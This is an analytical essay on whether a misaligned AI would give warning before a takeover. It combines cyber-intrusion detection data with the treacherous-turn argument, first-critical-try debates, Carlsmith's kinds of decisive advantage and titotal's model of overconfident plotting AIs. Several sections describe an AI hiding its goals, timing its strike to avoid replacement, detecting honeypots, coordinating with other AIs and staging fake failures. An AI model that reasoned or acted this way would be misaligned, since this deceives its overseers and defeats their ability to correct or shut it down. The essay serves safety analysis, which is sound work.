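Both cases are famous partly because they were unusual. Dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and when the intruder is detected, gives a broader picture. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

Victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside organisation told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. The median time before victims learned of the intrusion was 25 days when an outside organisation told them and nine days when they found it themselves.

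The length of intrusions varies widely around the overall median. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities, the median was 122 days. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders plant on network equipment where ordinary monitoring software cannot run, lasted 393 days on average. They illustrate Bejtlich's condition about visibility, because the intruders went where nobody was looking. Many organisations also keep their logs for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, points out in *M-Trends 2026* that after a stay of nearly 400 days such an organisation can no longer find out how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion reached. Defenders who detect the intruder are then unsure what to remove.

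These figures cover only intrusions that somebody found, at organisations that called in Mandiant. They are good evidence of how long detected intruders last, but very weak evidence of how many intruders are never detected. The most careful spies probably stay hidden longer on average than these figures show.

Some attackers now avoid the problem by being fast. One criminal group often breaks in and passes its access to another, which does the real damage. The median time between first access and this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A security team that treats the first alert as minor may not get another chance to stop the attack.

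### Ending a campaign and ending an attacker

FireEye's detection stopped SUNBURST but did not remove the spies. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy triggered a feature in the code that shut the backdoor down. Mandia said that this did nothing about intruders who had already moved on into a victim's network. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that getting them out would be "highly complex and challenging", and that they probably had other, undiscovered ways in. CISA was already investigating similar intrusions at organisations that did not use Orion.

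The group kept working. In May 2021 it sent malicious emails through a mailing account that belonged to the US Agency for International Development. In late November 2023 it got into Microsoft's corporate email by trying common passwords until one opened an old test account. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024, after the intruders had read messages belonging to senior executives and security staff, looking first for what Microsoft knew about them. By March 2024 they were using information from the emails to try to break into other Microsoft systems.

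A state intelligence service loses a tool and some time when a victim detects it, but it keeps its staff, its budget and its reasons for spying, and its officers usually can't be arrested. Each detection makes the next attempt harder but doesn't prevent it. In the combined formula, the response stops one attempt but barely changes the number of attempts. The IRA was in a weaker position because it lost people when the police caught them.

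Detection can also come too late for the victim. The intruders took about 300 of the tools that FireEye used to test its customers' defences. FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures so that others could block the tools, but it could not get them back. A victim also cannot take back an email that a foreign government has read. A spy gains information from the first day, so detection after four months protects only what the spy had not yet reached.

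The intruder's dilemma is different for criminals who encrypt a company's data and demand a ransom, because they have to hide only until the data is encrypted. After that, they want the victim to know. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Before they reveal themselves, these groups increasingly destroy backups and seize the systems that control who can log in, so that the victim cannot recover without paying.

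An AI that sought to take over would resemble these criminals more than the spies. It could not settle for a partial gain, as a spy can, because humans who noticed it halfway could still undo what it had done. It would have to stay hidden until no one could stop it, and a sensible plan would include first disabling people's ability to respond. AI agents have already carried out network intrusions, including the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. A takeover would be far larger than any intrusion Mandiant has investigated, which on Bejtlich's reasoning should give people many more chances to notice. But they would have to act on one of those chances before the AI no longer needed to hide.

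## A superintelligence that waits until it can win

The IRA survived its failure at Brighton, and Russia's spies survived the loss of SUNBURST. Both could recover from a failure, so they tried things that might not work, and their opponents learned from each attempt. An AI may have more to lose, because its developers can shut it down or retrain it. In the thought experiment behind the "one success" view of AI, the attacker does nothing wrong until it is almost sure to win.

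### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI systems far more capable than any human. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which AI spreads through ordinary life. A driverless truck crashes, a military drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the AIs' poor judgement. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Then some researchers test a much more general AI in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. It behaves better and better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, with fatal results.

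Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Such an AI knows that people would stop it from pursuing its goal, so it hides the goal and does what they want. Its good behaviour persuades them to give it more ability and more access, and it acts when it expects to win.

While it waits, this attacker leaves very little to detect, because it is doing the work people gave it. Its good behaviour is also poor evidence of its intentions, since a trustworthy AI would behave the same way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is treacherous, and that a treacherous AI and a trustworthy one would both pass every test. After a thousand passed tests, that person should still think the chance is 20%.

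The AI need not have planned this from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best way to do that is to be helpful. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it keeps the idea to itself. An earlier test that correctly found no hidden plan would then be out of date.

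Bostrom also describes an AI that does not mind if its developers shut it down, because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals. Such an AI might malfunction on purpose so that the engineers think they have learned something and trust the next system more. This case counts against the intruder's dilemma, because the defenders detect a fault and end up worse off. Bostrom offers it as one possibility among many and does not estimate how likely it is.

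Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took a similar view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to persuade its programmers that it was friendly, and to hide its real aims until it was nearly certain of victory. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, were blunter in 2025, writing that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" on the page *Will there be warning shots?* of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people before a successful one. They answer the page's question with "Maybe", because a much weaker AI might still cause a disaster first. But they doubt that the visible harm would grow in proportion to an AI's abilities, since, they argue, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy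 a tenth of the planet.

### When waiting pays

Whether an AI would really wait depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, being caught at 0 and continued obedience at 0.3. Obedience is worth something because an obedient AI may still get part of what it wants. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

so the AI acts only if *p* is above 30%. If it expected humans to respond to a failed attempt with something it valued at −0.4, it would need a 50% chance. An AI that got nothing from obedience, and had nothing to lose if it failed, would act on any chance at all.

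This rule leaves out time. Leaving obedience aside, suppose that being replaced by a newer model is worth 0 to the AI, the same as being caught. The AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now, and a 60% chance if it is still running in a year and acts then. If there is a 70% risk that its developers will replace it during the year, waiting gives it a 30% × 60% = 18% chance, so it does better to wait. If the risk is 90%, waiting gives it only a 6% chance, so it does better to act now. The two options are equal when the risk is about 83%.

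Humans would much rather face the AI that acts now. Its attempt fails nine times in ten, and each failure is a warning shot.

Yudkowsky expects an AI to hold out for near-certainty, and the same reasoning shows when it would. Suppose an attempt's chance of success rises by five percentage points every month. If the risk of replacement is 2% a month, waiting another month always improves the AI's overall odds, so it holds back until it is sure to win. If the risk is 20% a month, waiting improves its odds only until the chance of success reaches 20%. An AI still running at that point makes an attempt that will probably fail. Whether humans get a warning therefore depends heavily on how quickly they replace their AIs, and companies currently release new models every few months.

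Bostrom's point about successors is a reason to wait. Suppose the AI with a 90% risk of replacement within a year has a one in six chance that its replacement will share its goals and have the same 60% chance of success. Replacement is then worth 0.1 to the AI instead of 0, so waiting is worth 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is better than acting now. This applies only to an AI that cares about an outcome in the world, which its successors could bring about, since an AI that cares only about its own future still has to hurry. If misaligned agents can influence how their successors are trained, as in the cycle described earlier, a successor is more likely to share their goals.

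This assumes that the AI knows its own chances of winning, which is doubtful. If there were many AIs with unequal judgement, they would not all wait for the same moment.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky mainly worries that an AI that waits would keep humans from learning from failure. If they failed on the first critical try, when they first depend on an AI's motives, nobody would be left to learn from it. He thinks humans could solve the problem with unlimited retries. If they could go back four years every time an AI destroyed everything, he writes, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. Engineering usually matures this way. *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, also from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that early submarines often crashed, flooded or exploded, and that the survivors built better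 ones.

Carlsmith thinks the phrase "first critical try" combines several claims, which he separates in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He starts by observing that critical tries are common. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water is relying on it not being poisoned, and would not live to learn from a mistake. Anyone who never wants a certain failure to happen also has to avoid it the first time and every time after that.

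By definition, nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, but that alone does not make a given risk large. A small experiment near a supervolcano is in a sense a critical try, but it is no cause for concern if the evidence indicates that an eruption is extremely unlikely. So the argument also needs a reason to think that an AI that could take over might well do so.

Carlsmith also points out that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI attempting a takeover. And people do sometimes get complicated things right the first time. They landed on the moon by first working in conditions that were less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they needed. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry is that this approach will not work for AI. That may be true, but it does not follow from there being a "first critical try."

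He adds in a footnote that humans might survive the try without having done anything especially well. A scientist might think there is a 10% chance that the experiment will set off the volcano when in fact every way of doing it is safe. Similarly, ordinary training may turn out not to produce AIs that fake good behaviour to gain power later. People who went ahead without knowing this would still have taken a terrible risk.

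Passing the first try also does not end the danger, because a more powerful AI may follow. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats each later step into more dangerous conditions as another try that humans cannot repeat. If five such steps each had an independent 90% chance of going well, the chance of getting through all five would be 59%. The steps are probably not independent, though. Carlsmith thinks success at the first would be meaningful evidence that the methods behind it work, and the AI that passed might help with the next.

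### Four kinds of decisive advantage

The thought experiment usually features one AI against everyone. Carlsmith separates this from three other situations in which humans would depend on AI motives.

An AI has a *unilateral* decisive strategic advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Carlsmith counts copies of a system as one agent if they share a history and work towards the same outcome in the world, so a million copies of one model might count as one agent. A disaster then requires only that this one agent tries to take over. Carlsmith thinks humans could avoid creating such an AI by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system, and that they should work towards this. This is harder if one AI can improve or copy itself very quickly, or starts far ahead of the others.

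A group of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if they are able to work together and could take over by doing so. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid than a unilateral advantage, partly because of how humans would prevent the unilateral kind. They may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, or another AI to supervise one whose work they cannot follow. The defenders and supervisors could then take over together with the AIs they were meant to guard against, even if none could do so alone. Humans could reduce the danger by relying more on ordinary tools, on AI systems that do not act as agents, and on defences that are inherently easier than attack. They could also cut off the private channels that AIs would need to make a plan, although Carlsmith doubts that this would hold against highly superintelligent agents.

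AIs have a *short-term correlation* advantage if humans would lose control when enough AIs seized power within a relatively short time, even without coordinating. Independent agents are very unlikely to choose the same moment by chance, but they might react to the same event. A war or a natural disaster could make power easier to seize for all of them at once. One AI's open attempt could also set off others, either because it weakens the humans or because the others want a share of the power. Blocking communication between AIs would not prevent this, so Carlsmith thinks this advantage is harder to avoid than one that depends on coordination.

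A *long-term correlation* advantage is the same except that the separate attempts can be spread over a long period. This would be the worst situation, since the AIs could time their attempts much more loosely. But it is easier to prevent than the short-term kind, because humans have time to deal with one AI before the next one acts.

In Carlsmith's example, an AI escapes from its developer and starts copying itself on computers in one country, and then another AI escapes independently in a different country. The time between the escapes matters a great deal. Suppose humans take 30 days on average to find and contain an escaped AI, with the same chance of success each day. If the second AI escapes after three days, the first is still at large 90% of the time. If it escapes after 180 days, the first is still at large about one time in 400. If AIs kept escaping every three days, about ten would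 be at large at any time, compared with usually none if they escaped every 180 days. This assumes that humans do not get slower as the number of escaped AIs grows, which may be optimistic.

A longer window therefore helps, as we would expect from Bejtlich's reply. Each attempt is a chance for humans to notice, and they have time to respond before the attempts add up. The treacherous turn is so hard to defend against because it squeezes all of the misbehaviour into one short period.

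### Whether an AI can prepare unseen

To defeat governments, an AI in a data centre would first need computers that nobody can switch off, money, and people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Getting these takes many steps, and the intruder's dilemma applies to each. On this view, an AI cannot hide the growth of its power while it waits, even though it can hide its intentions.

Yudkowsky's best-known scenario is meant to require very little preparation. The AI gains access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory. The factory builds self-replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

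The plan is fairly easy to conceal. If it has four steps that each carry a 10% risk of making an outsider suspicious, the AI gets through unnoticed 66% of the time. Each step also looks like ordinary business. The engineering is much harder, because nobody has ever built machines like these and the AI would have to get them right with very little practice. The scenario therefore avoids the intruder's dilemma by assuming an enormous technical advantage. With a smaller advantage, the AI would probably need more steps and leave more traces.

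Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes a less exotic route in his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He imagines a world where AIs already run factories and data centres, write most code, manage most investment and would fight any war. They also do most of the monitoring of other AIs, because humans can no longer follow what is happening. Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed, even in the futures he considers good. The preparation is visible, but nobody recognises it because humans are doing it themselves for ordinary commercial reasons.

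The reply about visible preparation is therefore strongest when a single AI starts with little, and much weaker when AIs already run the things they would need to seize. In the second case, the useful warning sign would be how much people depended on AIs they could not check, which people could notice without catching any AI misbehaving.

### The AI's first try

The first critical try is also the AI's first try. It cannot try to overthrow the world's governments, fail, and start again with what it learned. Yudkowsky makes a related point about an AI that humans might build to do something drastic for them, such as destroying all the world's advanced computer chips. He writes that it would not get a thousand failed attempts "because people will notice". The same limit would apply to an AI that acted against its developers.

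The AI would decide when to act partly by estimating its own chances of success. It could practise some parts of a takeover, perhaps by breaking into simulated networks or learning from millions of conversations how to persuade people. But it would have no data on how armies, companies and other AIs respond to an actual takeover attempt. A careful AI might therefore wait much longer than it needed to, and an overconfident one might act too early and fail. If humans defeated it, they would learn far more from the attempt than from any laboratory test.

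Yudkowsky replies that a mind much smarter than a human could learn more from less evidence. He cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, so AlphaZero could play as many practice games as it needed. Politics and war have no such simulator. A superintelligence would presumably still predict them better than humans can, though nobody knows how much better. A review of the book in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

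Failure also has different consequences for the two sides. Humans can change their defences and carry on after a failed takeover attempt, but they get no further try after a successful one. Even a low chance of success for the AI may therefore be an unacceptable risk for everyone else.

### Learning from failures, and the AI that can tell

Christiano accepts that humans have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says Yudkowsky often slides from the claim that the first try must succeed to the claim that these earlier experiments and failures teach nothing.

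*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* makes a similar argument based on how AI develops. AIs pass human level in different skills at different times, so people learn something about the risks of each generation from the one before, and they also get better at defending themselves by using AI. It calls the opposing view "anti empirical" because no result from today's AIs seems able to change that view.

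Gradual progress also makes perfect concealment less plausible. To give no warning, AIs would have to become flawless at hiding their intentions while still making mistakes at everything else. If an AI let something slip in one conversation in a million and held a hundred million conversations a day, it would leave a hundred traces a day. People might not recognise them, though, because chatbots already make sinister remarks in jokes, in fiction or by mistake.

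Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the failures people can study come from the wrong kind of AI. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page from their book's website, they distinguish the time before AIs could kill everyone from the time after. They argue that researchers can safely test only an AI that sees no real chance to win, so the tests leave out the AI that matters, which does see one. They compare this to testing whether a colleague named Bob would make a safe dictator by putting him in charge of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his behavior there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

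Researchers could try to trick an AI into thinking that it had a real opportunity, a trap that security people call a honeypot. Under the decision rule, such traps can deter an AI as well as expose it. Suppose the AI that values obedience at 0.3 finds an opening that has a 60% chance of success if it is real, and half of all such openings are traps. If the AI cannot tell which are traps, its chance of success falls to 30%, which is no better than obedience. But if it recognises nine in ten traps, about 91% of the openings that still look real are real. Its chance of success is then about 55%, so it acts.

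Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the weakness of the method. An AI that falls for a trap differs from one that finds or builds a real way out and understands it in detail, and safety training that works on the first has never been tested on the second. Researchers could try to address this by reading the AI's internal states, but they would then be relying on a theory of how its mind works, and on that theory still holding after the mind has changed.

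Carlsmith agrees that this is the central difficulty, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes", but he is more hopeful about overcoming it. People trust close friends not to kill them without ever testing this. An AI also needs to be safe only in the situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one. And researchers can test an AI far more thoroughly than psychologists can test a person. If they see it deceive someone, they can rerun the scene thousands of times with small changes to find what triggers the deception.

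Carlsmith's plan depends on first making sure that the AI is not faking. Researchers can then study how its behaviour changes from one set of safe conditions to another, and expect what they learn to carry over better. He thinks this step could easily fail. Safe tests also become scarcer as AIs improve, because an AI that is good enough at manipulation may be dangerous even to talk to.

Christiano expects that if the problem is real, laboratories will probably produce fairly compelling demonstrations of it in advance. But developers who catch an AI misbehaving may simply train it not to do that again. The AI might then learn to behave, or it might learn that small acts of disobedience get caught and only a very large one is worth attempting. Christiano does not know which it would learn. If it learns the second, each correction removes a warning that developers would otherwise have had later.

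After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's investigators could trace the probable cause to a particular kind of wire near a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers, unlike other engineers, cannot trace failures this way because nobody understands the inside of their systems well enough, so developers retrain the AI until the bad behaviour becomes rare. This seems to me the best argument against relying on lessons from smaller failures, and it does not depend on the AI plotting perfectly. It would weaken if researchers learned to find the cause of a failure inside the system.

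### When detection comes too late

Once an AI has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom writes, "any attempt to stop it will fail". In the formula that combines the two maxims, *r*, the share of detections that lead to an effective response, has then fallen to zero, so a defender may notice every step and still lose.

The change is probably gradual, since an AI's chance of winning an open fight is a matter of degree. Suppose monitoring exposes 90% of takeover attempts and the rest succeed. If humans always defeat an exposed AI, its chance of takeover is 10%. If it would win half of its open fights, its chance is 55%. If it would win 95% of them, its chance is 95.5%, and even perfect monitoring would only lower that to 95%.

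The threat of detection can stop deterring an AI while humans would still probably defeat it. The AI that values obedience at 0.3 will act once its chance of winning in the open exceeds 30%, even if humans are certain to notice. At that point, humans would still win most of these fights.

Humans also need time to respond, which shortens the period in which a detection is useful. Suppose an AI needs 100 days of preparation before it can win openly, and humans detect this at a constant rate, taking 50 days on average. They notice before the AI is ready 86% of the time. If they then need 30 days to shut it down everywhere, they must notice within the first 70 days, and their chance of doing so is 75%. If the AI needs only 40 days to prepare, the same response time lowers their chance from 55% to 18%. If it needs less than 30 days, humans cannot stop it in time even if they notice immediately.

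The deadline for stopping a group of AIs depends on which kind of advantage they have. If they have a coordination advantage, humans need to find the plan, or close the channel the AIs use to coordinate, before the AIs act together. If they have a correlation advantage, humans need to contain each AI before too many others join in. Carlsmith warns that in either case humans will not necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, so they cannot count on watching most closely just before it.

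## A thousand plotting AIs that judge their chances differently

An AI that waits until it is nearly certain to win has to know roughly how strong it is. If many AIs are plotting separately, some will get this wrong, and the one that overrates itself most will probably act first. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) built a simple model of this in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after an online game player who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. On this view, humans would probably see failed attacks before a successful one. He warns that this is speculation about technology that does not exist, and that his simulations are meant as illustrations rather than predictions.

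### Why the first attack comes so early

Imagine a thousand AIs that all secretly want to take over. Each estimates how many years it must prepare for an attack to have, say, an 80% chance of success. The right answer is ten years. The AIs' guesses follow a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds of them lie between eight and twelve. Each AI prepares for as long as it thinks it needs and then strikes.

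Most of these AIs are roughly right, but the date of the first attack depends only on the lowest guess. When titotal ran the model many times, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years and never came close to year ten.

The arithmetic is the same as in the defender's dilemma. A single AI has a 0.135% chance of guessing less than four years, which is three standard deviations too low. With a thousand AIs, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^1000, or 74%. Many attempts normally help the attacker, who needs only one success, but here many plotters help the defenders, because one hasty plotter is enough to reveal the danger.

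The effect is weaker with fewer plotters. The table applies the same assumptions to different numbers of AIs and gives the average date of the first attack. For a thousand AIs, this average is slightly earlier than the most common date.

| Plotting AIs | Average first attack | Chance that it comes at least four years early | Chance that no AI attacks before year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | year 3.5 | almost 100% | practically zero |
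| 10 | year 6.9 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 3 | year 8.3 | 7% | 12.5% |
| 1 | year 10 | 2% | 50% |

titotal says that with three AIs, the first attack is as likely to come on time as to come four or more years early. Under his own assumptions, the chances are 12.5% for an on-time attack and 7% for one that early. This changes little, because the first attack still comes too early seven times in eight.

He also thinks there would be more than three, because successive versions of a model count separately. GPT-10 might have been able to conquer the world, but an overconfident GPT-8 could rebel first and get the company shut down. The number of plotters also depends on how often AIs turn against humans. If only one in a hundred did, a thousand AIs would include ten plotters and the first attack would come later, but the other 990 might help humans defend themselves.

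### AIs released one after another

In the basic model all the AIs start at the same time. In a second version, developers release them over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years for the earliest models to one year for the latest, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses about it falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker struck 7.6 years too early. The last models are much better at judging their chances, but they arrive in year five and aren't ready until about year six. By then an early model that badly overrated itself has had plenty of time to attack.

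The AIs win only in the version where titotal slowed everything down. Developers release models over 50 years, the preparation an AI needs falls from 100 years to one, and the standard deviation of the AIs' estimates of that time falls from ten years to 0.1. A first-generation AI that was three standard deviations too optimistic would still wait until year 70. The last models are ready in year 51 and know almost exactly how long they need, so the first attack comes from an AI that is right about its chances. If the earliest models need only 70 years of preparation, the first attack is premature again, because an early AI that is just two standard deviations too optimistic strikes in year 50.

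So the AIs win if they improve quickly while even the most overconfident early models still expect to need a very long time. titotal considers this unlikely and points out that it would also give people longer to catch the plotters. Another reason to doubt it is that no early model could count on running for 70 years, and the previous section's decision rule implies that an AI that expects its developers to replace it may do better to attack now, even at poor odds.

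### An early attack may still succeed

The model gives the date of the first attack but not its chance of success. An attack is premature if it comes before the AI's chance reaches 80%. If preparation pays off only at the very end, an attack in year 3.5 is hopeless. If the chance rises steadily from zero to 80% over the ten years, the same attack has a 28% chance of success, which is a terrible risk for everyone else.

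The attacks after the first one matter too. In the basic model, about 23 of the thousand AIs will have attacked by the end of year six. If each attack has a 5% chance of success and humans do nothing about the early failures, there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. This is the defender's dilemma, so the model is reassuring only if the first failure leads people to stop the other plotters.

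titotal expects a strong reaction. He mentions the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of passengers taking off their shoes at airports, and Chernobyl, which held back nuclear power for decades despite a fairly low death toll. He also thinks that one attack might set off others, as the remaining plotters would expect a crackdown and grow desperate. That would expose more of them before they were ready, but people would have to deal with many attacks at once.

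### When the AIs make the same mistakes

The early first attack depends on each AI making its own mistakes. AIs that learned from similar data by similar methods probably have many mistakes in common. We can split each AI's error into a part that is the same for all of them and a part of its own. The variance of the total, which is the square of the standard deviation, is then the sum of the two parts' variances. With *s* for the common share of the variance and *c* for the common error in years, the average first attack among a thousand AIs comes at about

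10 + *c* − 3.24 × 2 × √(1 − *s*)

The 3.24 is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the lowest of a thousand independent guesses and the mean. If the AIs' errors have no common part, the formula puts the first attack at year 3.5. If the common part makes up 90% of the variance and the common error happens to be zero, the first attack moves to about year eight.

The common error will usually not be zero, and if it makes all the AIs too pessimistic by a few years, none of them attacks early. With a 90% common share, the chance that no AI attacks before year ten is about 14%, but with independent errors it is practically zero. The plotters have to be very alike before the argument fails, because a moderate common share makes much less difference. At a 50% share, the first attack comes around year 5.4 on average, and the chance that no AI attacks early is only 0.1%.

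Error the AIs have in common also leaves humans less time to respond. With independent errors, about four years pass on average between the first attack and the point when a tenth of the AIs have attacked. With a 90% common share, that takes about 15 months. This is closer to Carlsmith's short-term correlation advantage, in which separate attempts come too close together for humans to deal with one before the next.

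The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expects advanced AIs to be very similar. Training a large model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of a few models instead of training their own. Rival developers will imitate whatever worked, since a failed training run is expensive, and they will use each generation of AIs to help build the next. If one such AI were hiding bad intentions, the rest probably would be too. Hubinger thinks they could then easily coordinate to turn on humans at once, so he thinks a warning is unlikely. Another researcher who agreed with him compared the AIs to a ship's crew planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they are strong enough to win.

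Critics reply that companies adapt the same model to very different jobs, which may also change its goals, and that even identical AIs can have conflicting interests, as similar people do. Hubinger answers that this adaptation mostly directs a general model to a particular job and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. Nobody has settled this for AIs capable of plotting a takeover. Even copies with exactly the same goals can reach different conclusions because each sees different information, and there may be a great many copies. A million AIs with a 90% common share would launch their first attack around year 6.9 on average, the same as ten AIs with independent errors.

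### Evidence from current AIs

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how far AIs' mistakes overlap by giving 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Using that as the common share in the formula would put the first attack around year 6.9 when the common error is zero.

However, that figure exaggerates how much the models' judgement overlaps. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two models guessed independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions where the answer was yes half the time. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

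A better measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, on this measure, errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If this continues, the AIs most capable of a takeover would also be the most alike, which supports Hubinger's side.

Current AIs also tend to overestimate their chances. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving coding tasks before they tried, and every model was too optimistic. In another experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of contracts that paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but they accepted too many contracts because the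 estimates were too high. After some failures, several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, became choosier, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same pattern in newer models. They overestimated their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the overestimate was two or three points larger on the harder of two sets of tasks. Small models judged their own chances less accurately than the leading ones did, as titotal's version with successive releases assumes.

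Optimism shared by all the AIs would make every attack come earlier. If it made each AI underestimate the preparation it needs by three years, then with a 90% common share the first attack would come around year five instead of year eight, although most of the others would follow around year seven. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits the present danger from several kinds of misalignment, but that AIs' self-knowledge could improve quickly. Judging how armies and governments would react is also very different from coding, so these results are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

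### Coordination and caution

Independent errors would be much less of a problem for AIs that could talk to each other. If the thousand AIs in the basic model pooled their guesses, their individual errors would mostly cancel out, and the average would typically be within about three weeks of the truth. Pooling would not remove an error they all shared. Humans should therefore worry most about a varied group of AIs with a private channel, which is a good reason to close such channels, as Carlsmith suggests.

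titotal doubts that thousands of AIs with very different training could keep such an agreement. If even 10% of them were irrational, the rational ones could not be sure whom to trust. Some might form a cartel to destroy the reckless ones, but people might notice the cartel, and its members would have a lot to gain by betraying it.

An AI might also correct for its own overconfidence without talking to anyone. Bostrom and his co-authors studied a related problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), in which several well-meaning agents can each take a step that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, someone takes the step more often than is best, because the most optimistic agent decides. But *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that this result depends on the agents being irrational. A rational agent about to act would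 notice that nobody else has, and suspect that its own estimate is too optimistic.

An AI about to strike in year 3.5 might reason the same way and decide to wait. To reason this way, it would need some idea of how many other plotters there are, and they are all hiding. They may also be rivals, in which case waiting risks letting another AI win first. And the first attack still comes early if even one AI does not reason this way.

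Another objection is that AIs might insist on near-certainty, say a 99.999% chance of success, so that even one that misjudged its readiness and attacked too early would probably win. titotal accepts that some AIs might be this careful but sees no reason why all of them would be. At the other extreme, an AI that cared enough about an enormous prize would attack with a one in a million chance of winning it. He does not think such fanatical AIs are likely, but less extreme ones would also attack before they were nearly certain of winning, especially as no AI can wait forever. His answer is good if the AIs have many different attitudes to risk, but much weaker if they are copies of one model, which would probably all be equally cautious.

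He concedes that the argument would fail if an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable almost overnight, because there would be no time for failed attempts in between. He considers growth that fast extremely unlikely, and adds that AIs too weak to trigger it might still attack before it began.

### Whether people would heed the warning

The AI that is worst at judging its chances may also be bad at attacking, and a laughable attempt could persuade people that there is nothing to fear. titotal thinks this is a problem only if there are few plotters, because a series of attacks, each a little stronger than the last, would eventually convince everyone of the danger. He also expects warnings from less ambitious schemes, since seizing a company or a small country is easier than seizing the world, and more people would want to try it with an AI's help.

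*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which argues for halting the development of more powerful AI now, is more pessimistic. It says a warning works only if, among other things, it comes early enough and suddenly, surprises people, and makes them hostile to further AI development. A gradual series of attacks isn't sudden enough, because people get used to each new level of harm. They may also respond by buying more AI to defend themselves. Covid-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic.

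Yudkowsky and Soares expect any warning shot to come from a much weaker AI. They add on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a disaster probably wouldn't implicate superintelligence, and that it would be easy to blame on a bad product. *Preparing for a warning shot* takes a middle position. It argues that the old assumption that no warning would come looks weaker now, but that almost nobody is working out what to do when one does. That question is no longer hypothetical, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

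I find the complacency objection more serious than the doubts about whether a warning would come. An early failure gives humans time, but it reduces the number of later attempts only if they react strongly.

### Failures that an AI stages

Simon Lermen, who writes about AI safety, warns that an AI might stage a failed takeover, much as the AI in Bostrom's example malfunctions on purpose. The AI staging the takeover could let a weak safeguard, such as an added instruction in its prompt, seem to stop it. Its developers might then rely on that safeguard for more powerful AIs. Alternatively, an AI that had already copied itself to outside computers could stage a failed attempt to scare developers into halting rival projects, which would give it more time for its real attempt.

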